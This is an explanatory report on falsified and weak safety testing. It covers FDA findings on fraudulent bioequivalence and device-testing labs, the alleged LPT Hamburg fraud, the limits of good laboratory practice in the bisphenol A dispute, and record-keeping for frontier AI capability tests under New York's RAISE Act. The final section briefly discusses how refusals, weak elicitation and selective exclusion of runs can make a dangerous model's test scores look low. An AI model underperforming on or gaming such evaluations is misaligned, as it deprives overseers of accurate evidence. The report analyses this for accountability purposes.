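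A falsified study does not prove that the product is bad. An equivalent generic can fail by chance in a study with too few volunteers, and a CRO might then alter the samples to avoid paying for a larger study.

### What journal readers learn

Doctors and researchers who rely on journals may never hear of an FDA finding. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), by Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, covers clinical trials in general, not only bioequivalence studies. Seife identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, including false information in 22. Only three of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned what the inspectors had found, and Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the problems. The number of affected trials was probably higher, because the FDA blacks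 out names in many inspection documents.

Garmendia and colleagues followed this up in 2019 by recalculating published apixaban meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of the blood thinner. They left out a large trial in which the FDA had found falsified data, and about a third of the conclusions changed. Leaving out the whole trial also discards the honest data from its other sites, so the original conclusions may still be right. But a researcher who had read only the trial's journal article would not have known there was a reason to redo the analyses without it.

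## Falsified data from toxicology laboratories

The falsified bioequivalence studies fell outside GLP because they tested whether two products were equivalent, not whether they were safe. Toxicology laboratories work under GLP, with the quality assurance units, archives and inspections that regulators introduced after Industrial Bio-Test. Even so, former employees of a German laboratory have said that its staff falsified GLP studies for years. The FDA has also refused all data from three Chinese laboratories that test medical devices.

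### The Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology in Hamburg

The Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT) was one of Germany's largest animal testing laboratories and ran safety studies for drug and chemical companies. In October 2019 the German public television programme FAKT, which does investigative reporting, accused it of fraud. FAKT had worked with two animal rights organisations, Cruelty Free International and SOKO Tierschutz, and with an employee who was secretly gathering evidence. According to Radio Free's *Extensive chemical safety fraud uncovered at German testing laboratory* (2020), the employee found that staff had replaced dead animals without telling the authorities.

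Five former employees then came forward. One told FAKT in November 2019 that he had forged study documents and was expected to "improve" results that were not what the laboratory wanted. *Dangerous Confidence in “Good Laboratory Practice”* (2020), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites reports that the manipulation went back to 2005. The environmental group PAN Europe alleged that staff had changed tumours to "inflammations" in the data to please clients.

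Someone who admits to forging data has little obvious reason to make it up, and testimony from several former employees is more convincing than testimony from one. But their testimony does not show which numbers in particular reports are false, and a regulator would need to know that before deciding which studies to reject.

The German authorities acted first on animal welfare. In February 2020, *Animal welfare provisions and Good Laboratory Practice*, from Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR), reported that the local district authority had withdrawn the operating licence of LPT's Mienenbüttel site. The authority did so because it suspected breaches of animal welfare rules, not because it had found the data to be false. The federal states, which monitor laboratories in Germany, were responsible for handling the GLP allegations.

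The allegations also affected the EU's assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. PAN Europe's *Fraud in German laboratory casts additional doubts on the 2017 re-approval* calculated that at least one in seven of the GLP studies on glyphosate came from LPT. That figure shows how much evidence a finding of fraud could affect, not how many of the studies were false. PAN Europe wrote as if the fraud had been proved, but the group of national authorities assessing glyphosate was more cautious. Its statement *AGG about fraud suspicion*, published by the Dutch pesticide regulator Ctgb in March 2020, called the matter "only a suspicion" and said the group would reject LPT's studies if fraud was proven or there were serious doubts about the laboratory's procedures. The European Medicines Agency does not appear to have published a finding on LPT's drug studies, so it is unclear which medicines, if any,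 relied on false results.

The FDA inspected LPT in 2012, 2015 and 2018, before the scandal, according to Global Key Solutions' *LPT Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology GmbH & Co. KG*, a compilation of inspection records. If the manipulation began in 2005, it was under way during all three inspections. The FDA classified the 2012 inspection as "voluntary action indicated", its middle category, but Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 770067* lists it under drug quality assurance, so it may not have been a GLP inspection.

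The alleged methods would have been hard for any inspector to detect. If a technician replaces a dead rat with a live one under the same number, the weight sheets show no gap, and only a count of the animals might expose the switch. If someone changes a tumour to an inflammation before the pathologist signs the report, the signed report will match the final tables, and inspectors do not ordinarily examine the slides themselves. An employee in the animal room, however, could see a colleague replace the rat.

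### Three laboratories that tested medical devices

Part 58 covers medical devices as well as drugs. A catheter manufacturer, for example, has to show that its materials do not harm the body, and often pays an outside laboratory to test them. In the guinea pig maximization test, technicians check whether a material causes skin allergy. In a muscle implantation test, they place pieces of it in rabbits' back muscles. A laboratory runs the same few tests for many clients, and harmless materials should all give similar results, so a dishonest laboratory could easily reuse an old report.

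On 20 February 2024 the FDA (2024) warned device makers that a growing number of outside laboratories were supplying data that they had fabricated or duplicated from other submissions. Within weeks it had inspected two of them, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. It has since refused all data from three laboratories:

| Laboratory | FDA inspection | Warning letter | Refusal of all data |
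|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link, Tianjin | February–March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | 26 February 2025 |
| SDWH, Suzhou | March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | Published 22 May 2025 |
| CCIC Huatongwei, Suzhou | January 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 12 June 2026 |

SDWH is the trading name of the Sanitation & Environment Technology Institute of Soochow University. Lachman Consultants describes a notice of 25 June 2026 that links to all three refusal letters, but only the one to CCIC was new. The FDA (2025) also sent a warning letter to a fourth Chinese laboratory, Jiangsu Kerbio, which is not on the FDA's list of refused laboratories.

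Inspectors could see from the records of individual studies at Mid-Link that something was wrong. According to FDA's warning letter, *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the records showed several animals in the same study gaining exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. Mid-Link's president and a study director agreed that this was not possible. The director explained that when technicians could not get a stable reading, they added something to the previous day's weight and recorded the result instead of a measured weight.

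The FDA found the copying by analysing data in Mid-Link's reports. Groups of guinea pigs tested on different dates had identical sets of starting weights, and tests for toxicity to cells gave identical or nearly identical results. In December 2024 the FDA asked Mid-Link to explain the matches and say whether other studies had the same problem. Mid-Link promised an investigation but offered no explanation, and the FDA refused its data eight weeks later. The finding against SDWH was also based on data analysis, according to the FDA's *Notification of Data Integrity*.

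### Why matching weights point to copying

CCIC's reports contained guinea pigs whose weights before and after the test matched those of animals in its studies of other devices. CCIC said that its guinea pigs weighed between 300 and 330 grams at the start. If the balance shows tenths of a gram, there are 301 possible starting weights. Suppose that the animals then gain between 55 and 75 grams, which allows 201 possible gains, and that every value is equally likely. The chance that one guinea pig matches another on both weights is:

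1/301 × 1/201 = 1/60,501

Two studies with 30 guinea pigs each have 900 possible pairs of animals, so the expected number of accidental matches is:

900 ÷ 60,501 = 0.015

One match is therefore weak evidence if the FDA has compared many reports. A set of 100 reports contains 4,950 pairs, which would produce about 74 matches by chance. But those matches should be scattered across the pairs, and the chance of finding at least three between two particular reports is less than one in a million. Real weights cluster around the average, which makes accidental matches somewhat more common, but several in the same two reports would still be very hard to explain by chance. In some of CCIC's matches, the animals' identification numbers were also the same.

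CCIC replied that its guinea pigs came from one supplier, started at similar weights and grew up in similar conditions. It also suggested that poor care might have made their weights similar. The FDA answered that similar conditions do not produce identical animals, and that poor care would probably make their weights vary more. CCIC also reported that a technician had denied copying the data.

Other results were suspicious because they lacked the usual variation. The guinea pigs' weights rose in almost a straight line, and they gained on average 36 to 68 percent less than expected, yet the reports contained no mention of illness or departures from the protocol. In seven rabbit studies, with 84 animals and 560 implantation sites, staff recorded no bleeding, tissue reaction or other abnormality. CCIC said that technicians wrote "normal" when they judged a symptom unrelated to the implant.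 The FDA replied that they should record every symptom before anyone decides its cause. A wound might come from the surgery or the material, and a reader who sees only "normal" cannot check the technician's judgement.

The rabbit studies also contained identical microscope findings for different devices. CCIC said the pathologist had resigned, and its study director considered the pathologist mainly responsible for those results. The FDA did not accept this explanation, because the study director is responsible for the whole study and had signed the microscope records too.

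### The photocopies at CCIC

In January 2025, inspectors at CCIC had access to the handwritten sheets behind the reports. FDA's warning letter, *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025), describes nine guinea pig studies, run by four study directors, in which staff had reused photocopies of six pages of source data, including the technicians' signatures. In the rabbit studies, staff appeared to have photocopied observation sheets and changed only the week number and the date.

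The study directors also wrote their reports from templates that already contained results and conclusions. A quality assurance unit that compared such a report with photocopied data might have found that the two agreed. It could have detected the copying only by comparing different studies or by noticing that a signature was in exactly the same place on every sheet.

The FDA announced the inspection on 27 December 2024. When the inspectors arrived on 6 January, they found that someone had modified every study folder on the archivist's portable drive on about 5 January. The archivist and the quality assurance manager said that they had been adding protocols and sample forms that they had never archived. Even after these changes, the archive room held only seven of the 21 study records that the inspectors first requested. The master schedule omitted 14 of the 26 studies they asked about. Although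 the notice had given staff time to fill some gaps, the inspectors still found the photocopies.

CCIC rewrote procedures and retrained staff. The FDA objected that CCIC had corrected the studies named in the FDA's letters without looking for the same faults in its other studies. CCIC's defence also included three documents that SDWH had produced, apparently among them reports on the animals' health and surroundings. The FDA did not consider these documents reliable because it was already refusing SDWH's own studies.

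### What device makers had to do

In its 2024 letter, the FDA told device makers to check that a laboratory is qualified and to verify all its results independently before submitting them. It admitted that a single company might find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had copied data from an unrelated submission, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Medical device manufacturers must remain vigilant to ensure data integrity*. It still expected companies to notice improbable or impossible results. The catheter maker could plot the guinea pigs' weights and see a straight line, but it had no way to see that the same weights appeared in a competitor's report.

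If a submission depends on data from a refused laboratory, the FDA may be unable to authorise the device, even if the device is safe and its maker did not know about the copying. Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025) notes that in similar cases the FDA has required companies to repeat the studies at another laboratory or justify the reliability of the results. It seems almost impossible to justify the reliability of copied data, so most of these companies would probably need new tests.

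A sponsor that becomes suspicious may also have to tell the FDA. Section 58.217 requires a sponsor that stops a laboratory's work on a study for an application it has already submitted to notify the agency within 15 working days and give its reasons.

### What the three methods of detection can miss

A whistleblower can report events that left no trace in the records, as LPT's former employees did. But regulators can't control when a whistleblower comes forward, and if the manipulation in Hamburg did begin in 2005, it went on for 14 years before the public heard of it. Inspectors can visit on a schedule and ask questions, which is how the FDA obtained Mid-Link's explanation of the 0.5 grams, but they see only some of the studies.

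The regulator can compare submissions because it has reports from competing companies, which don't have each other's. A laboratory also has all of its own reports, and the FDA asked both Mid-Link and CCIC why they had not noticed the anomalies themselves. The reports must list each animal's weights, because averages alone would hide most of the matches.

Such a comparison could miss a forger who invents new weights for every study, with realistic variation, and it would miss a single relabelled tumour of the kind alleged in Hamburg. The three refused laboratories are therefore a poor guide to how common falsification is, since copying is among the easiest kinds to find.

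### Disqualification and refusal of data

The formal penalty for a laboratory that breaks the FDA's GLP rules is disqualification, under sections 58.200 to 58.219 of Part 58. The head of the FDA must find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that lesser measures, such as warnings or rejecting individual studies, have failed or are likely to fail. The FDA does not have to prove that anyone was dishonest. It first sends the laboratory a notice proposing disqualification, and the laboratory can ask for a hearing before the final order.

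Suppose the FDA disqualifies the laboratory that ran the 90-day rat study in 2026. The agency may presume the study is unacceptable, even though the laboratory completed it before it was disqualified, and may require the sponsor to show that the laboratory's faults did not affect the study. If the sponsor cannot show this, the FDA disregards the study and may withdraw an approval that depended on it. A study the laboratory begins after disqualification cannot support an application unless the FDA has reinstated the laboratory. To be reinstated, the laboratory must describe what it has corrected, and the FDA may require an inspection.

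There appears to be no public count of how often the FDA has disqualified a laboratory. In the device cases, it used a less formal measure. Section 58.215 allows it to refuse "any particular" study that did not follow GLP, without disqualifying the laboratory. The device centre went further and refused everything from Mid-Link, SDWH and CCIC until they resolve the problems. For new submissions, this has much the same effect as disqualification.

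Refusal can be much quicker, but the laboratory can reply only in writing, so it could argue that the FDA has in effect disqualified it without a hearing. That argument is weaker for Mid-Link, which did not explain its matching data when given the chance, than it would be for a laboratory that had a plausible explanation and wanted someone other than its accusers to consider it.

The table compares both measures with removal from a national GLP programme, a penalty available in countries that follow the OECD's guidance:

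| | Disqualification | Refusal of all data | Loss of GLP status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the FDA | The FDA's device centre | The national monitoring authority |
| Laboratory's defence | A hearing | A written reply | An appeal |
| Earlier studies | The FDA may presume them unacceptable | Rejected until the laboratory resolves the problems | Each regulator decides |
| New studies | Not considered until reinstatement | Rejected until the laboratory resolves the problems | Other countries need not accept them |

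Losing GLP status can affect a laboratory's business in many countries at once, because the mutual acceptance of data applies only to GLP studies. But the authority that inspects a laboratory may not be the one that receives its studies. In the Hamburg case, the glyphosate assessors had LPT's reports but were waiting for a German state authority to review the allegations. The FDA both inspects laboratories and receives their reports, so it could cite CCIC's photocopied sheets and matching weights in the same letter.

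## What compliance with good laboratory practice does not show

A laboratory can falsify nothing, archive everything and still run a study that had little chance of finding what it was looking for. Suppose the highest dose in the 90-day rat study damages the liver of one rat in 20. That group contains 20 rats, so the chance that none of them has a damaged liver is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

More than a third of the time, the study director would truthfully report 20 healthy livers. An inspector could trace every finding to its slide and notice nothing wrong, because the records would be accurate. The fault is that the study used too few rats, and Part 58 sets no minimum number.

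Compliance with GLP supports the claim that staff did the study as they recorded it. Whether the study could have detected the harm depends on the animals, doses, measurements and group sizes. Similarly, a test of an AI model can miss an ability if the testers prompt the model badly. Good records let a reviewer see these choices, which may still be poor.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. BPA weakly mimics estrogen. The FDA has estimated that people take in less than 1 microgram of BPA per kilogram of body weight (µg/kg) a day. Toxicologists disagree about whether doses this low can harm an animal or a child, particularly before or soon after birth.

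In 2008 the FDA concluded in a draft assessment that BPA was safe at current exposures. Like the European Food Safety Authority, it relied mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. In the commentary *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008), thirty-six scientists objected that the agencies had set aside hundreds of publicly funded studies reporting harm at low doses, mainly because those studies did not follow GLP. They argued that GLP covers record-keeping and does not guarantee that other scientists could repeat a result or that the study measured what it was meant to measure.

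Much of their criticism concerned two studies led by Rochelle Tyl at RTI, a research institute in North Carolina. The first, published in 2002, used a strain of rat that the critics considered insensitive. They said it responded to ethinylestradiol, the estrogen in contraceptive pills, only at 50 µg/kg a day or more, while women on the pill take about 0.3. Tyl pointed out in her reply, *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009), that US government scientists had detected estrogenic effects in Sprague-Dawley rats, the stock she had used.

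Tyl's second study, in mice, had a positive control, a group given a substance already known to cause the effect. If that group does not react, a negative result for the test chemical means little. This group ate about 100 µg/kg of estradiol, the natural hormone, per day and did react. Vaginal opening, a sign of puberty, occurred at about 21 days of age instead of 25 or 26.

The critics replied that the dose was far too high to prove the mice sensitive. In many of the experiments they cited, BPA was about 1,000 times weaker than the comparison estrogen. If the mice needed 100 µg/kg of estradiol to react, they would need this much BPA:

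100 × 1,000 = 100,000 µg/kg a day

That is more than 100,000 times the FDA's estimate of what people take in. Tyl answered that she had chosen the estradiol dose because it produced the widest range of effects, and that a tenth of it had enlarged the uterus in young females. She also objected that the critics' comparisons came from other estrogens, injections and implants, or cells in a dish, rather than from animals that had swallowed estradiol. Her answer shows that the mice could respond to estrogen. But by the critics' ratio, even the smaller dose corresponds to roughly 10,000 µg/kg of BPA, so the positive control could not show that the study would detect a very weak effect.

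In two earlier mouse studies, the researchers gave some mice diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic estrogen, as a positive control and saw no effect. A government expert panel later rejected both studies as unusable. Tyl says that one of the critics, Frederick vom Saal, had recommended the dose, and that nobody had ever replicated its expected effect. If so, the mice may have been normal, but the studies would still lack evidence that they could have detected an estrogen.

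The two sides also argued about why the prostates of Tyl's untreated mice weighed more than 70 milligrams when other laboratories usually found about 40. The critics suspected that technicians had weighed other tissue along with the gland. Tyl replied that the slides showed no extra tissue and that prostates grow with age. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) noted that she had given the age of the same mice as 14, 18 and 24 weeks on different occasions. She corrected the age to between 16 and 19 weeks. In her own table of other laboratories' results, the only mice with prostates above 60 milligrams were 77 weeks old, so the critics were right that the weights were unusual, but they did not establish the cause. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) suggested that a polycarbonate fire at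 RTI about three years before the experiments might have exposed the animals to BPA.

According to Tyl (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, FDA auditors spent 11 days at RTI in 2009 inspecting the records of both studies and reported no findings. Such an audit can establish how old the mice were, because a GLP laboratory has to keep the dates, but not whether the mice would have responded to a lower dose of estrogen.

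### What each side established

Staff of five trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council, defended GLP in the letter *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that agencies should not exclude a study merely because it did not follow GLP, but thought GLP studies deserved more weight because an agency can obtain all the raw data and analyse them again. Reviewers for a scientific journal usually see only a summary.

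Myers and colleagues had more confidence in peer review and in replication by independent laboratories. Tyl gave examples of academic findings that had passed peer review and then failed replication, including a paper with fabricated data on hormone-like chemicals. These examples are a good argument for keeping raw data, but they do not answer the objection that a fully documented study may use the wrong animals.

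The critics and the trade associations disagreed about how much weight GLP should carry, not about whether to keep it for industry studies or whether to consider academic ones. The critics showed that compliance is poor evidence of a study's sensitivity, while the trade associations showed that a journal article is a poor substitute for raw data. Neither argument establishes whether low doses of BPA are harmful.

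### CLARITY-BPA

The US National Toxicology Program, the FDA and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of research in a programme called CLARITY-BPA. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) describes the design, which centred on a two-year GLP study in rats at an FDA laboratory in Arkansas. Some groups of rats received one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 µg/kg, each ten times the last. Other groups received one of two doses of ethinylestradiol, or only the liquid used to carry the chemicals.

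Dosing began in the pregnant mothers and continued in the pups from the day after birth. For some pups it stopped at weaning, at three weeks, and for others it continued for life, so the researchers could look separately at the effects of early exposure. They assigned between 46 and 50 rats of each sex to each BPA group for examination at two years, and about 20 more for examination at one year.

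The FDA laboratory also sent tissues and blood to university teams, mostly from littermates of the rats in the main study. Thirteen funded projects measured things that guideline studies usually omit, such as gene activity and the number of egg follicles in the ovary. The teams generally did not know which dose an animal had received. They had to submit their raw data to a government database, where an administrator checked that the files were complete and locked them before anyone revealed the doses. Blinded clinical trials use a similar precaution, but Part 58 does not require it.

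The programme also had to deal with contamination. In a 90-day study that preceded it, untreated rats had about as much of a BPA by-product in their blood as rats given 2.5 µg/kg. The researchers suspected that the controls had picked up BPA from rats given very high doses in the same rooms. Even with accurate records, comparing those controls with the lowest-dose group could reveal little about the effects of that dose.

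In CLARITY-BPA, some controls again shared rooms with a group on an extra-high dose, and eight of ten females tested from those rooms had the by-product in their blood. The researchers could identify the animals and days concerned from the housing records, but they could not have discovered the contamination from those records without testing the blood.

### Two readings of the results

The main study reported no harmful effects below 25,000 µg/kg. At that dose, it reported possible changes in the females' reproductive organs and the males' pituitary glands. Two reviews by university researchers concluded that BPA was harmful at 2.5 µg/kg, with effects in the brain, heart, ovary, prostate and mammary gland. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) argued that even 25,000 µg/kg had done no harm. An American Chemistry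 Council group funded that analysis.

| Who interpreted the data | Lowest dose they considered harmful |
|---|---|
| Authors of the main study | None below 25,000 µg/kg; possible effects of BPA at that dose |
| University researchers in two reviews | 2.5 µg/kg |
| Badding and colleagues | None, up to 25,000 µg/kg |

One reason for the disagreement is that many of the low-dose effects disappeared at higher doses. The university researchers consider this plausible for a chemical that acts like a hormone. The main study's authors saw isolated results with no consistent pattern across organs, ages or doses. Badding and colleagues add that the main study covered several hundred kinds of measurement. If BPA had no effect at all and the researchers made 500 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, they should expect this many false alarms:

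500 × 0.05 = 25

So we cannot conclude much from the number of low-dose findings alone, and the calculation does not show which of them are false. It would be more informative to choose a few of the measurements in advance and repeat them in new rats.

The main study and the university projects also measured different things. The university researchers reported fewer ovarian follicles at 2.5 µg/kg, while the main study reported lighter ovaries and more ovarian cysts at 25,000 µg/kg. These results neither replicate nor contradict each other.

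The two sides can disagree about whether the same finding counts as harm. The extra cysts appeared at one year in rats whose dosing had stopped at weaning, and ethinylestradiol also caused cysts. Guidance from the EPA and the OECD lists cystic follicles among effects that may be harmful. Badding and colleagues accept that BPA might have caused the extra cysts, but call them harmless because cysts are common in ageing rats and were not more frequent at two years or in rats dosed for life. But an excess would be harder to see at two years, when more of the untreated rats have cysts.

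The positive control, ethinylestradiol, worked better in CLARITY-BPA than in some earlier studies. The higher dose had clear effects in females, which shows that the rats could respond to estrogen. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* (2021) contrasts these effects with the lack of consistent low-dose effects from BPA. But if BPA also acts in other ways, as Myers and colleagues believe, the response to ethinylestradiol cannot show whether the study would have detected effects produced in those ways.

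### Test guidelines, positive controls and expert review

Defenders of GLP can reply that nobody relies on it alone to make a study valid. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010) stressed in a second letter, *Good Laboratory Practices*, that GLP studies for regulators must also follow official test guidelines, which specify suitable animals, doses and measurements. Before the OECD or a national agency adopts a new test, several laboratories try it on known chemicals, sometimes without knowing which ones, and experts comment on the draft guideline. This process provides evidence that the test can detect the effects it was designed for.

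New test guidelines also take a long time to develop. In 1996 Congress called for new tests for hormone-disrupting chemicals. According to Myers and colleagues, the tests were due by 2000, but the EPA did not announce a set of procedures until 2009. Tyl herself notes that nearly all the new measurements in current guidelines began in exploratory research. An agency that considers only guideline studies will therefore tend to miss a new kind of harm until the guidelines cover it.

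Positive controls could reveal problems with a particular batch of animals or feed, but guideline studies do not normally need them because, Tyl explains, the design has already been validated. Her 2002 rat study had none, and she relied on a separate study with rats from the same supplier. That is weaker evidence than a positive control in the same experiment, since feed, animals and technicians can change between studies. Guidelines for tests of nerve damage require a check with positive controls every year.

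Expert reviewers can look for such weaknesses but do not always agree on them. In *Qualichem In Vivo*, Maxim and van der Sluijs (2014) asked 12 experts to rate two controversial BPA studies with a structured questionnaire. The experts' ratings contradicted those of the safety agencies' committees. This shows that a committee's approval can depend on who sits on it and what they are asked, though 12 people and two disputed studies cannot show how often agencies misjudge quality.

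### Cost and the choice of design

Vom Saal and Myers call GLP "costly" and say that research funded by the US National Institutes of Health rarely follows it. A contract laboratory can include the cost in its price, as in the estimate for a long rat study that the FDA relayed in 1979, but a university laboratory may have no client to charge. Large guideline studies are also expensive because they use many animals, a cost separate from that of quality assurance staff. Tyl used 28 mice of each sex per group in every generation, while the university study that first reported enlarged prostates had six or seven males per group.

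If regulators accept only GLP studies, most of their evidence will come from companies that sell the product, or from governments. CLARITY-BPA is a partial solution, because the university teams did not have to run their own GLP animal facilities. But studying that one chemical took two federal agencies and years of work.

Sponsors can also influence the result through the study's design. Vom Saal and Myers reported that every industry-funded study had found no low-dose effects of BPA, while more than 200 government-funded studies had found some. This is consistent with companies choosing insensitive tests, but does not prove that they do. A guideline study funded by Japan's health ministry also found no effects. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* (2011) attributes much of the difference to the purpose of the research, because companies run the standard tests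 that regulators demand and universities look for new mechanisms. Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results.

GLP offers little protection against a sponsor that chooses its design selectively. A company could try two strains of rat in exploratory work and use the less sensitive one in the official study. The protocol would still correctly name the strain used. A regulator that suspects this can ask for another study, as European authorities did when they requested tests of BPA in mice because of doubts about the rats.

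### How regulators now use other studies

The EPA may treat data from studies that did not follow GLP as "insufficient", but its rules do not require it to. EFSA has gone further in using academic work. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure* (2010) criticised the agency for relying on a few GLP studies of BPA and not using nearly 1,000 others. For its *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), EFSA assessed how well each animal study was done and how relevant it was to people. It considered both the main CLARITY-BPA study and the university projects.

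EFSA then set a tolerable daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, 12,500 times less than the lowest dose in CLARITY-BPA. It based the limit on an increase in Th17 immune cells in the spleens of mice. The European Medicines Agency disagreed, partly because it thought CLARITY-BPA had shown no effect on these cells, but according to *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), nobody in the programme had measured them.

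A commission of the German Research Foundation also criticised EFSA's choice. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024), it calculated that official limits for BPA since 2006 had differed by a factor of 250,000. It argued that scientists do not know whether more Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen lead to disease, or whether BPA has the same effect in people. It objected that the study's raw data were unavailable. If the laboratory had worked under GLP, EFSA could have asked for every mouse's cell count, but it would still have had to decide what the counts meant for human health.

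## What frontier AI developers must now record about capability tests

Outsiders may find AI developers' published test results as hard to check as the mouse study behind EFSA's limit for BPA. Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most powerful of its time, a company usually runs capability tests, which check whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The company publishes the scores in a document often called a system card but normally keeps most of the underlying records private. As of December 2026, American state laws require large developers to publish summaries of these tests but mostly do not require them to keep the records.

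### What a capability test produces

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computers. Its testers set up 40 practice machines, each with a security flaw and a secret string of characters that the model can read only by exploiting the flaw. The model can only write text, so the testers connect it to a program, often called a scaffold, that runs the commands it writes and sends back the results. Each run ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Another program, the grader, checks the answer. Because a model can respond differently to the same instructions, the testers run each task ten times, which makes 400 runs.

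A reviewer who wanted to check the final score would need these records:

| Record | What it contains | What a reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact saved copy of the model | Whether the company released the model it tested |
| Prompts | The instructions the model received | Whether the model knew what to do |
| Tools and scaffold | The software the model could use and the program that ran its commands | Whether it failed for lack of a tool |
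| Sampling settings | The amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and the limit on its length | Whether the limit cut off its answers |
| Transcripts | Every command and reply, in order | Whether it exploited the flaw or found the string another way |
| Grader outputs | The verdict on each run and the grader's version | Whether the grader rejected correct answers |
| Failed and excluded runs | Runs that crashed, and the reason for leaving any out | Whether the testers dropped results selectively |
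| Compute spent | The amount of text the model processed and the computing time | Whether the model might have done better with more |

The failed runs can change the score considerably. If 60 runs end because a practice machine crashes, and the model succeeds in 102 of the other 340, the testers could report either of these results:

102 ÷ 340 = 30 percent

102 ÷ 400 = 25.5 percent

The first leaves out the crashes and the second counts them as failures. Either may be reasonable, but if the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 28 percent, the choice determines whether it has to add them. A reviewer would want to know whether the testers made that choice before they saw the results.

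Transcripts matter most when the score is low, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model failed at the tasks or refused to try them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model might decline all 400 hacking prompts and score zero, just like a model that tried and failed. But someone who found a way around the refusing model's refusals might get very different results.

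Grading is harder when there is no secret string to check the answer against. If the test asks for advice on growing a virus, the testers may have another AI model grade the answers using a written marking scheme. The record then needs to include the scheme and the version of the model that applied it, preferably with a sample of answers that human experts graded separately.

### How effort changes a score

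Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Fine-tuning is further training, for example to stop the model refusing requests. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. A low score may also spare the company extra safeguards or a delayed release, which gives the company less reason to elicit the model's best performance.

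Anthropic's announcement of its Claude 4 models in May 2025 gave two scores for one model on the same test. The test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems in which a model must repair faults in real software. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7 percent in the ordinary setup. In the second setup, it made several attempts at each problem. Anthropic discarded those that broke the software's existing tests, and a separate scoring model picked the best of the rest. The score rose to 80.2 percent. In numbers of problems, the difference was:

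(0.802 − 0.727) × 500 = 37.5

The model was the same in both cases, so a reader who saw only the two percentages might have thought Anthropic had improved it. This was a test of an ordinary skill, but extra attempts can matter even more for dangerous ones. Suppose a model breaks into a certain machine in 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

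1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A developer that reported a 5 percent success rate per attempt would be accurate, but a criminal who could make 20 attempts would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The 64 percent figure is more relevant to hacking, where the intruder can see which attempt worked, than to advice on growing a virus, where a novice with 20 different answers might not know which one to follow. A reader therefore needs the score, the number of attempts, the method of choosing among them and the amount of computing used.

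### New York's original rule

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature had passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bill S6953-B, would have required many of these records from companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They would have had to record the specific tests and results used to assess a model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

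The company would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. If it released a model in March 2027 and withdrew it in September 2029, it would have had to keep the records until September 2034. The bill would also have required the company to keep its full safety protocol, including the dates of any revisions, for the same period. Someone could then have checked whether the company had changed its testing plan after seeing the results.

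The rule had weaknesses. An outsider can repeat the hacking test with the prompts, the scaffold and the practice machines, so a company could have argued that it didn't need to keep the 400 transcripts of what the model wrote. The rule also covered only tests "used in any assessment", so the company might have left out a trial run it had decided not to use. The state could ask to see the safety protocol, but the bill had no similar clause for the test records.

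### What the amendment left

Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill S8828, replaces the existing article of that law in full and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text no longer requires companies to record tests in enough detail for others to replicate them.

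Companies must instead publish information about their tests. The fullest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For each new model, they must also publish a report or system card that summarizes their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

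A company may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The bill does not specify when the five years begin.

Suppose the system card for the model in the hacking test includes two successful commands, and the company redacts them so that nobody can copy them. The five-year rule requires the company to keep those two commands. It could delete the 400 transcripts the day after publication without breaking that rule, because they were never in the document and so were not redacted.

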